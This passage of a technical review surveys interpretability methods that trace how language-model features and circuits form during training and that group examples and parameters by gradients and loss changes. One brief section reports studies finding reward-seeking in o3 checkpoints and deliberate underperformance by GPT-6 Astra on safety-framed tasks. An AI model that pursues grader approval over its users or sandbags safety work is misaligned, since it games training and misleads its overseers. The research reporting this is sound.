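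Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those involved in induction appeared mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction needs information about previous tokens. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31) and was based on another model's complexity ratings of 100 features.

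Ge and colleagues linked features to abilities by estimating how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Detectors for plural nouns appeared first, followed by detectors for the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". The features that contributed most changed over time. Across checkpoints, removing a few tens of features disrupted the ability, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it.

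Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints to look at what happens once an ability stops improving. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. For each feature i, they estimated the effect Eᵢ of removing it at three checkpoints, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

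share at checkpoint c = |Eᵢ(c)| / (|Eᵢ(1B)| + |Eᵢ(4B)| + |Eᵢ(286B)|)

A detector for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most early on. A detector for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. The model was about as accurate at 4 billion tokens as at 286 billion, but it used partly different features. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared between languages tended to replace features specific to one language, again after accuracy had levelled off.

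An analyst with only the final weights could find the late features but couldn't tell that different features had done the same job earlier in training. However, this finding depends on the crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues checked that crosscoders with three random seeds reconstructed the activations about equally well, but the crosscoders' features may still differ between seeds, as those of sparse autoencoders do. Some apparent replacements could come from the way the crosscoder divides up the activations. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, and people wrote the feature labels by hand.

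### One ability, changing heads

Attention heads are fixed parts of the architecture, so it is easier to tell whether one has changed its role. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the heads and MLPs of OLMo-7B, an open language model, as it learned 160 facts such as Canada's capital. They used 40 snapshots taken between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at 2,731 billion. At each one they traced the output back through the network, kept the connections that contributed most, and sorted the components by how widely they contributed. A "general" head helps to predict most of the sentence, while an "answer-specific" head contributes to the answer for a particular fact.

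The model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on facts about places at 104 billion tokens, and on facts about people at 293 billion. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for answer-specific heads. The final set of answer-specific heads had an overlap of only about 0.2 with the set at the last earlier snapshot. (The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.)

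That last comparison exaggerates the instability, because 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues also traced contributions without ablating the heads. They counted a head as active when its score passed 0.1, so a head near that threshold could appear to switch roles after a tiny change in score. The MLPs seemed more stable, but each contains thousands of neurons, whose changes could average out.

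Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, added ablations. The study covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, each with about a billion active parameters. At up to ten checkpoints of each model, Xu tested every attention head on random sequences with a repeated token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position at least 50 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly.

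All three models had induction heads by 6 to 20 billion tokens. At least two thirds of the heads in each final circuit passed the test within the first 2 per cent of training. But many other early induction heads didn't last, and the first and final circuits overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.33. OLMoE's strongest early head fell from 165 times the even spread to 3 times, and its second strongest fell from 156 times to 1. A researcher who only traced the final circuit's heads backwards would have missed both heads.

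The circuits contain only about three to six heads, so one head can change the overlap considerably. The overlap is low in OLMo 1B because heads joined late, not because heads dropped out. Xu also had only one training run per model, which is little evidence of how much turnover to expect in another run.

The ablations tested whether the heads that lost the induction pattern still contributed to induction. The three in Pythia had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing them early in training lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made no clear difference. One head in OLMoE had instead begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction requires. Removing it from the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of a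 total of only 4 to 5 per cent. The OLMoE head therefore still had a role in the induction circuit, although the loss of the induction pattern had suggested that it, like the Pythia heads, no longer did.

Xu's dates don't quite match those of Ge and colleagues. Pythia 1B had strong induction heads by step 3,000, whereas most induction features in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia appeared after step 10,000. The models differ in size, and a head may also copy tokens well before the network has separate features for the many contexts where copying is useful. The date assigned to a mechanism therefore depends on whether the researcher counts heads or features.

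Biderman and colleagues cite a similar result from other circuits, where the overall mechanism stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the particular components changed. They conclude that a claim like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a scientific theory. But the specific neuron may be what matters to someone who wants to repair one finished model.

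### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Comparing dates assumes that the change really happened at a particular time. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities are artefacts of how researchers score them. They compared models of different sizes, but the same problem can arise in comparisons between checkpoints.

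Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives a score of p¹⁰:

| Probability per token | Average loss per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The scoring rule can make a model that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 appear to make no progress and then acquire the ability suddenly. A researcher who looked for a component that formed during the apparent jump would be trying to explain an artifact of the scoring rule.

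The induction result stands despite this objection. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between losses, which reflects small improvements, and it still more than doubled in a short part of training. They got the same pattern with other token positions. In the addition network, the test loss also fell sharply, even though the restricted loss shows that the circuit had been improving for thousands of epochs. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly on a continuous measure while its cause builds up slowly. A smooth average loss can also hide abrupt improvements on particular kinds of example, as in the four-weight model.

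Measures of components need the same scrutiny. Xu's circuits use a cut-off of 50, but cut-offs from 30 to 100 gave overlaps of 0.2 to 0.5, so the turnover doesn't depend on that choice. The spacing of checkpoints is harder to correct for. In OLMo 1B, attention sinks went from 7 per cent of heads to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, too far to distinguish a sudden rise from a gradual one.

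### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

All of these language model studies concern pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. This raises the worry that a model will learn to pursue the rating itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. Because the versions came from the same run, differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain the trend.

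*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Both studies track behaviour, which can show when a tendency grew but not which parts of the network produce it.

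## Grouping by gradients taken at a single checkpoint

A single checkpoint is enough to compute gradients, and they describe the loss only near that checkpoint's weights. Methods that use gradients are often mistaken for studies of training because gradients drive training. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one example.

Several methods use these gradients to look for components. They rely on the inference that if two examples push the same parameters in the same direction, the network probably uses the same component for both. The reasoning is that a component with no part in a prediction receives no gradient from it, because small changes to its weights don't change the prediction.

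The four-weight model shows the idea at its cleanest. The loss on a type A example is ½(1 − ab)², and its gradient with respect to (a, b, c, d) is

(−b(1 − ab), −a(1 − ab), 0, 0).

With every weight at 0.1, a type A example gives the gradient (−0.099, −0.099, 0, 0) and a type B example gives (0, 0, −0.099, −0.099). The usual way to compare two gradients is by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the cosine is 1 for two examples of the same type and 0 for two examples of different types. Grouping the examples by cosine therefore gives two groups, and the nonzero entries in each group's gradient identify one of the two pairs of weights.

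But ab is only 0.01, so neither pair does anything useful yet. The gradients separate because no example has both inputs switched on, which was true before training began. Gradients can therefore show where a component could form without showing that it has formed.

### When there is no error left

Both gradients contain the remaining error as a factor. By t = 10 in the original run, when only the first pair has formed, each nonzero entry of the type A gradient has shrunk to about −0.0000015, while those of the type B gradient are −0.245. Raw loss gradients are therefore largest for what the network hasn't yet learned. At a perfect fit, when the components are complete, all the gradients are zero and their cosines are undefined.

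Rescaling every gradient to length 1 helps until the error is so small that rounding and noise determine the gradient's direction, but it doesn't remove the effect of the error's sign. Suppose the fitted model outputs 1 for two type A examples with noisy targets of 1.1 and 0.9. The gradients are (−0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), so their cosine is −1, although both predictions come from a and b.

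The gradient of the output itself does not depend on the error. At the final weights, it is (1, 1, 0, 0) for type A and (0, 0, 1, 1) for type B. Another option is to differentiate a measure of the output's distance from a reference output r, such as ½(f − r)². A reference of 0 gives the same two gradients, but a reference of 1 gives zero again because every output of the fitted model is 1. The reference therefore has to differ from the output under study.

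### One group for each example

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, introduced an early version of this approach, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). They conjectured that networks learn discrete skills, or "quanta", roughly in order of how often the data call for them. To look for these skills in a language model, they computed the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each of many tokens and then calculated

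ĝᵢ = gᵢ / |gᵢ|, Cᵢⱼ = ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ, and Sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(Cᵢⱼ)/π.

C holds the cosines, and S turns them into similarities between 0 and 1. Spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used to group neurons, then groups the tokens.

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 90 per cent). They reasoned that a model has no mechanism to find where it predicts badly, and that easy tokens are more likely to depend on a single skill. This choice favours tokens with the smallest gradients, so the rescaling matters. They left out the gradients of the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, which might reflect the words themselves more than the computation in the layers between those matrices.

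Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. One more abstract cluster contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, whatever the number. On a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of a comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and another contained predictions of nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

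QDG only groups examples, and a cluster suggests that some shared machinery exists without isolating it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) adds this step by clustering passages by gradients, activations or both, and then building a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for each cluster. It describes evaluating these clusters and circuits as an open problem. Isolating the machinery may also be hard, since *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that features are spread across a model's components, which makes it difficult to move the features for one task into a smaller network.

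A test on a task with known parts gave QDG mixed support. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 parity problems of unequal frequency, each depending on its own three bits. Gradients from the same problem were more alike on average than gradients from different problems. But the cluster sizes did not match the problems' true frequencies, which fell as rank (from most to least common) to the power −1.4, while the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1. In the language model, the researchers measured −1.24 where their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

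QDG also worked poorly on tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, and the researchers excluded many of them. This gap is significant because induction, the mechanism behind such copying, is among the best established in transformers.

A larger problem is that clustering puts each token in exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic". As Pythia models increased in size, the loss on most tokens improved at several points, which suggests that several skills contribute. The four-weight model has the same problem if an example switches on both inputs, with a target of 2. At the initial weights, all four entries of that example's gradient are −0.198, and its cosine similarity with the gradient of each original type is 0.71. Clustering must either group the example with one type, which misses its connection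 to the other, or create a third group, although the model has no third component.

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, measured how much this matters. Their method, NPEFF, replaces each gradient with a Fisher information matrix, which says how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's predictions for input x:

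F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

The sum covers every possible answer y, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no correct answers. It then approximates each matrix as a mixture:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each h is a direction in parameter space, and W records how much each example depends on it. NPEFF thus groups parameters and examples together. The sign problem disappears because h and −h give the same matrix.

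Matena and Raffel compared NPEFF with gradient clustering on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. They also ran a hybrid that looks for mixtures but uses only the gradient for the model's chosen answer. To detect mixtures, they counted factors whose 16 strongest examples all had the same correct answer, but for which the model didn't always predict the same answer. Such a factor seems to track the right answer even when other influences on the prediction outweigh it.

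| Method | Sentiment (2 answers) | Topic (10 answers) | Intent (151 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtures of gradients | 14.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Mixtures of Fisher matrices | 15.0% | 1.9% | 20.5% |

Allowing mixtures accounts for almost all of the difference when there are two possible answers, but it isn't enough when there are 151, because the gradient for one answer contains too little information about the others.

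They also moved the model's weights along the directions that each method found. With gradient clusters, predictions on a cluster's most typical examples changed 4 to 33 times as much as predictions on random examples, depending on the task. With mixtures of the same gradients, the ratio was 16 to 51. Some effect is guaranteed, since a gradient is the direction that changes those predictions fastest. The comparison between methods is more informative. Averaging the gradients in a cluster seems to combine directions that a mixture keeps separate.

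### Directions that rebuild the gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start from the parameters. Their method, L3D, looks for a set of directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, such that a few of them can rebuild the gradient of any example. To avoid vanishing gradients, it ignores the correct answer and uses a reference output r, taken from another randomly chosen example:

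gᵢ = ∇ D(f(xᵢ), r)

D measures the difference between the two outputs: squared error for numbers, or KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. L3D then learns two matrices:

sᵢ = V_in gᵢ and ĝᵢ = V_out top(sᵢ)

The scores sᵢ measure how much each subnetwork contributes to the gradient. The function "top" keeps the largest tenth of the scores in a batch and sets the others to zero. V_out, whose columns are the subnetworks, then turns the remaining scores back into a gradient. Training minimises the relative error |g − ĝ| / |g|. Each subnetwork can change a weight matrix only along a few input and output directions, which saves computation.

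L3D therefore groups parameters directly. Its scores also group examples, and an example can belong to more than one group. For instance, the example with both inputs switched on could use both pairs. However, the method's choice of reference would not work on the original four-weight model after training, because all of the model's outputs would be the same.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks built to contain known subnetworks:

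- A network that compressed five inputs into two hidden units and then restored them. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with a relative error of 19 per cent.
- A network that computed ten weighted combinations of ten inputs, so that the computations shared weights. The error was 6.4 per cent, and the coefficients read off the subnetworks closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).
- A network whose 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. L3D had eight subnetworks available, used one for each of the six groups, and left two unused.
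- A network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. L3D again found a subnetwork for each input, but with an error of 32 per cent. The researchers attribute much of this to the fixed limit of one tenth, which allowed less than one subnetwork per example on average.

These are good recoveries, but the researchers had to choose the number of subnetworks. When they allowed only three for the squaring network, L3D covered three of the five inputs. In the network with grouped inputs, subnetworks restricted to a single input and output direction worked nearly as well as subnetworks with five, although the researchers had built the groups to need five.

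Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed that subnetwork's outputs, but in the squaring network, large movements also began to affect other outputs. Gradients in general describe only the effects of small changes, so they can mispredict the effects of large ones such as ablation. In the fitted four-weight model, the gradient predicts that setting both a and b to zero will lower the output by 2. The output actually falls by 1, because the product of a and b only drops from 1 to 0.

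A gradient direction also isn't a share of the weights. If a were 2 and b were 0.5, the model would behave identically, but the output gradient for type A would be (0.5, 2, 0, 0). The gradient would still identify the right pair of weights, but the larger weight would have the smaller gradient. Methods that split the weights have moved away from gradient estimates. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) relied on these estimates while acknowledging that they aren't always accurate, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) judge components by ablation instead.

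Chrisman and colleagues then tried L3D on two larger models. They split one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters into 100 subnetworks. The relative error in reconstructing the gradients was 40 per cent, but most of the subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role. One affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another affected the choice of a second child's name after "Lily and". In one block of the image classifier MobileNet-v3-small, the error was only 23 per cent, yet the subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 per cent of them were unused. The researchers describe these results as mainly qualitative, and nobody knows the true subnetworks of either model.

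### Gradient Atoms

Some parameter directions have much steeper curvature than others and can dominate any grouping of gradients. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, corrects for this before looking for shared directions. For each weight matrix, Rosser estimates the Fisher information, which serves as a measure of curvature, and finds its main directions Q and their strengths λ. Each gradient then becomes

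ĝ = Qᵀg / √(λ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the trained four-weight model, where the curvature along the first pair is nine times that along the second, the correction would shrink the first pair's part of a gradient by three times as much, so that the rarer component would count for more in any gradient that contained both.

Rosser rescales the corrected gradients to length 1 and approximates each as a sum of a few "atoms" from a learned set:

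ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder applied to gradients. It uses the coefficients α, most of which are zero, to group examples, and the atoms d to group parameters. The researcher can convert the atoms back into changes to the weights.

The experiment used Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Fine-tuning trained only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen model, with 2.2 million parameters in total. The atoms describe directions within this adapter, so they can't divide up the frozen model's four billion parameters. Computing the gradients requires the training documents and the fine-tuned weights, but no record of how fine-tuning proceeded.

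Rosser learned 500 atoms and gave each a coherence score, the average cosine between the uncorrected gradients of its 20 strongest documents. Using uncorrected gradients guards against patterns that the correction creates. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 above 0.1; Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five highest-scoring atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. These atoms reflect the kind of response more than its subject. Some tasks had several atoms, and code generation had five of the top 50. The results also depend on the penalty that keeps the coefficients sparse. At a tenth of the chosen penalty, a typical atom covered about half of the documents, and at ten times the chosen penalty, every coefficient was zero.

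Rosser tested whether the atoms affect behaviour by adding five of them to the weights, or subtracting them, at several strengths. The table shows how often the model displayed each behaviour on 100 questions, using the most extreme results at any strength in either direction.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
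| Code blocks | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is the strongest result, since a damaged model is unlikely to start writing lists. The falls are harder to interpret. At high strengths the yes/no atom made the model incoherent, which would by itself stop it answering yes or no. Moving the weights equally far in random directions would help separate specific effects from general damage. Code blocks and bulleted lists moved further up than down, which does not fit Rosser's conclusion that suppression is easier than amplification.

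An atom's coherence score was a poor predictor of how much it could control the model's behaviour. The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect of the five but one of the lowest scores. A coherence score indicates that some documents would change the adapter in a similar direction, but not how much the model's behaviour depends on that direction.

### From shared gradients to shared mechanisms

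Finding circuits is one way to test whether examples with similar gradients share a mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used gradients with respect to activations, not parameters, to estimate how much each connection in a model contributes to each example. They clustered the examples by these estimates and found a separate circuit for each cluster.

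They first showed that the grouping matters because a circuit can pass the usual test while combining two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for arithmetic failed on a task of identifying which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task failed on arithmetic. But when they mixed the two datasets, ordinary circuit discovery returned one circuit that recovered 92 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70 per cent on the box task.

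The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did.

Clustering completely separated different tasks and largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. For 4 of those 7 pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with 2 when the researchers split the examples at random. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently better than random splits. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right because random splits often performed equally well.

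False matches have a simple source. For one weight matrix at one position in the text, the gradient is the matrix's input x multiplied by the error signal δ that flows back from the output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(x₁ · x₂)(δ₁ · δ₂).

Gradient similarity is therefore a demanding measure, because it requires similarity both in what drives the computation and in what it affects. These two properties often gave different groupings when Lange and colleagues clustered neurons. But two passages can also score highly just because they contain the same words and have the same next word, which may be why so many QDG clusters predict a single token.

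Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found a case where such overlap explains half of the result. Lin trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 29 and compared examples by the dot products of their output gradients, which don't vanish when the network fits the data well. The main patterns in this table of similarities formed two blocks, one matching waves in the two input numbers and the other matching waves in their sum and difference. The network's known algorithm uses both kinds of wave.

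However, the first block was already present in the untrained network. Each number had its own input, so the first-layer gradients of two examples could overlap only if the examples shared a number. This arrangement produces waves regardless of what the network has learned. Anyone who looked only at the finished network would have concluded that training produced both blocks. Comparing the gradients with those of a randomly initialised network reveals this mistake, as the same kind of comparison does for sparse autoencoders.

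The second block passed this test. Its match with waves in the sum was weak at initialisation and grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalise. Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, where it identified 13 of 14 grammatical properties better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. Lin didn't intervene on any of these patterns, so the evidence that the addition networks use them is their match with the known algorithm, and the evidence for Gemma is only correlational.

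## Grouping by how parameters and losses change along the training path

A series of checkpoints records how far each parameter moved during training, and when. A gradient at one checkpoint gives only the direction in which each parameter would move next. Several methods use the series to group parameters or examples with matching histories, on the theory that parts of a network that change together probably work together.

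### Crediting each parameter with part of the fall in loss

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation, which divides every change in the loss among the parameters. For a small training step, parameter i receives

Aᵢ = (gradient of the loss for parameter i) × (movement of parameter i).

A negative value means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. A parameter has a value of zero if it moves where the loss is flat or if it stays still, even on a steep slope. The values add up to the total change in loss, apart from an error caused by curvature. In one image classifier, this error made the formula overstate the fall in loss by about 1,190 per cent. Lan and colleagues brought the error below 1 per cent by averaging the gradient over the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and by using shorter intervals where necessary.

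In the four-weight model, a and b each account for 0.22 of the fall in loss, and c and d for about 0.025 each. Almost all of the contribution from a and b comes before t = 5, while nearly nine tenths of the contribution from c and d comes after t = 10. Grouping the weights by when they contribute therefore finds both pairs.

Real networks are much noisier, and a single parameter's credit over a short period is mostly noise. In small image classifiers, only 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters helped on an average step, and most parameters helped on about half the steps. In one network, the weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

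Lan and colleagues found a clearer pattern in whole layers. For each class of handwritten digit, they picked out the 20 steps on which each layer contributed most to learning that class. In a three-layer network, all three layers peaked on the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. But this synchrony doesn't help distinguish components, because it extends across the whole network.

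### Splitting each example's loss curve

The average loss can hide sudden improvements on particular examples, and a single example's loss can hide them too if the example depends on several abilities. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed both problems with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). It splits each example's changes in loss among directions in parameter space, which can involve many parameters at once:

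1. At a series of checkpoints, compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives its curvature in every direction. From each checkpoint, take the direction of greatest curvature (the top eigenvector) that is at right angles to all the directions chosen so far.
2. For each example x, direction b and interval between checkpoints, estimate how much movement along b changed the loss on x.
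3. Drop the directions along which the average loss doesn't fall over training. The steepest directions often reflect back-and-forth oscillation instead of learning.
4. Add up the changes over time to get a curve for each example. Then cluster the curves for one direction at a time, leaving out examples whose loss rose along that direction.

The estimate in step 2 is

POLCA = (b · gₓ)(b · Δθ) + ½ λₓ (b · Δθ)²

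where gₓ is the example's gradient, Δθ is the movement of the parameters, and λₓ is the curvature of the example's loss along b. The second term corrects for curvature, which the method's choice of directions makes large. Computing λₓ for every example would cost too much, so POLCA scales the curvature λ for the whole dataset:

λₓ ≈ λ × (change in b · gₓ) / (change in b · g)

where g is the gradient for the whole dataset. In practice the correction made little difference. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of similar curves. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, and it leaves outliers unassigned.

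The four-weight model shows why POLCA takes directions from several checkpoints. At the start of training, the direction of greatest curvature raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Training keeps the two weights equal, so it never moves in this direction. Once a and b have formed, the greatest remaining curvature is in the direction that raises both. Later checkpoints add the corresponding two directions for c and d. Step 3 drops the unused directions, leaving one for each pair. Type A examples improve only along the first pair's direction, and type B examples only along the second's.

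An example with both inputs switched on gets about three quarters of its improvement from the first pair and the rest from the second, much later. POLCA can place the example in a cluster for each direction, whereas Quanta Discovery from Gradients can assign it to only one group.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They tracked its predictions of 5,000 output digits and took 50 directions, one every 200 training steps. Clustering the digits' ordinary loss curves mostly recovered their positions (thousands, hundreds, tens or units), because the model learned the positions at different times. Of the two methods, only POLCA recovered carrying, the need to add a 1 from the column to the right. The table gives the highest share of digits with a carry found in any one cluster, and the percentage of clusters whose breakthrough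 came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

| Curves clustered | Highest share with a carry | Late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.51 | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation, 50 largest parameters | 0.79 | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.90 | 3% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 0.97 | 36% |

With random digits, a carry reaches the tens or hundreds column 45 to 50 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.51 is barely better than chance. But the comparison favours POLCA, which clusters the data separately for each direction and so has many more chances to produce one pure cluster. The score of 0.90 for random directions suggests that much of the gain comes from splitting up the loss, whichever directions are used. High-curvature directions matter more for finding late breakthroughs. But that measure dates a breakthrough by the point where a curve's slope changes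 most, and even a curve with no sharp change has such a point.

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. They labelled a cluster automatically if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70 per cent of its tokens, or of the words at a fixed position just before them. They then refined the labels by hand. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

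These labels describe examples, not parameters. Each direction specifies how the parameters moved, but nobody has removed that movement to check whether the matching ability disappears. Random directions would also be a useful control for the English labels, as they were for addition.

### Predicting when abilities form

If a breakthrough means that a new component has formed, a theory of when breakthroughs happen could help to tell components apart. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) builds such a theory on Michaud and colleagues' conjecture that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta.

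Suppose that a fraction p of the examples need a quantum that the network lacks. Their gradients push the parameters towards it with average strength s, and the other examples push neither way. Each training step then moves the parameters about ηps in the right direction. If they have a distance d to cover, the time needed is

T ≈ d / (ηps) = κ / (ηp), where κ = d/s.

Minniti and colleagues call p the demand for the quantum and κ its conditional complexity. The complexity is conditional because it depends on what the network can already do. For example, a network that has learned to square numbers can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which should be easier than learning the eighth power directly.

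The four-weight model follows this law. Both pairs have κ = ln 99 / 2 = 2.30, so the pair for the rarer type, which is one ninth as frequent, takes nine times as long to reach one half. In the run with unequal starting weights, κ is 6.91 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. Dividing these by the frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, gives that run's times of 7.68 and 5.49. The rarer type's pair forms first because it starts closer to its target.

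Minniti and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training a small MLP on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty but unequal frequency. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Repeats with new random seeds or a new assignment of frequencies to tasks gave correlations of −0.77 to −0.63, so frequency consistently affected the order of learning but didn't fully determine it. Each task's loss fell sharply, but the weighted average loss fell smoothly, taking about 23 times as long as a typical task's drop.

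They also built composite tasks on top of simpler ones. When each composite task appeared in the training data 1.1 times as often as the simpler one, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 cases. When it appeared five times as often, the network learned the composite task first in 73 of 96. The data mixture can therefore change the order in which a network learns the same set of tasks, and perhaps which components it forms.

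### Recovering units from a transformer's checkpoints

Minniti and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction, from checkpoints to quanta. They trained a three-layer transformer to turn digits into words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", using only 300 numbers. For each predicted word e, layer and checkpoint t, they calculated how much the next update to that layer should help:

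P(e, t) ≈ Λₜ × (gradient for word e) · (gradient for all the training data)

where Λₜ is the total learning rate until the next checkpoint. They approximated this table of values as

P(e, t) ≈ Σ a_q(e) ρ_q(t)

where a_q(e) is 1 if word e uses unit q and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ_q(t), which can't be negative, says when the unit was learning. They added units one at a time until the next would explain less than 3 per cent of the layer's original variation. This left 13 units, each of which groups words that the same updates helped at the same times.

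The units explained 45 to 53 per cent of the squared values in P, depending on the layer. An approximation with the same number of units but no restrictions on the signs or sizes of its numbers explained 75 to 79 per cent. Part of the gap comes from updates that made some predictions worse. These accounted for about a fifth of P by absolute size, and a sum of non-negative terms can't represent them.

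To test whether the units could do the task, the researchers fitted a second model in which each unit switches on for its own words and adds to the output. Four channels let earlier units pass information to later ones. This model had about a third as many parameters as the transformer and chose the same next word 85 per cent of the time. It named 46 per cent of new numbers perfectly, compared with 70 per cent for the transformer.

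The researchers looked for simple descriptions of when each unit was active, such as "the number should end here", and tested them on new numbers. Only 6 of the 13 units had a description that scored at least 0.7 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. A larger share of the smaller parts inside the units, 23 of 39, reached that score. Removing all four channels lowered the second model's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

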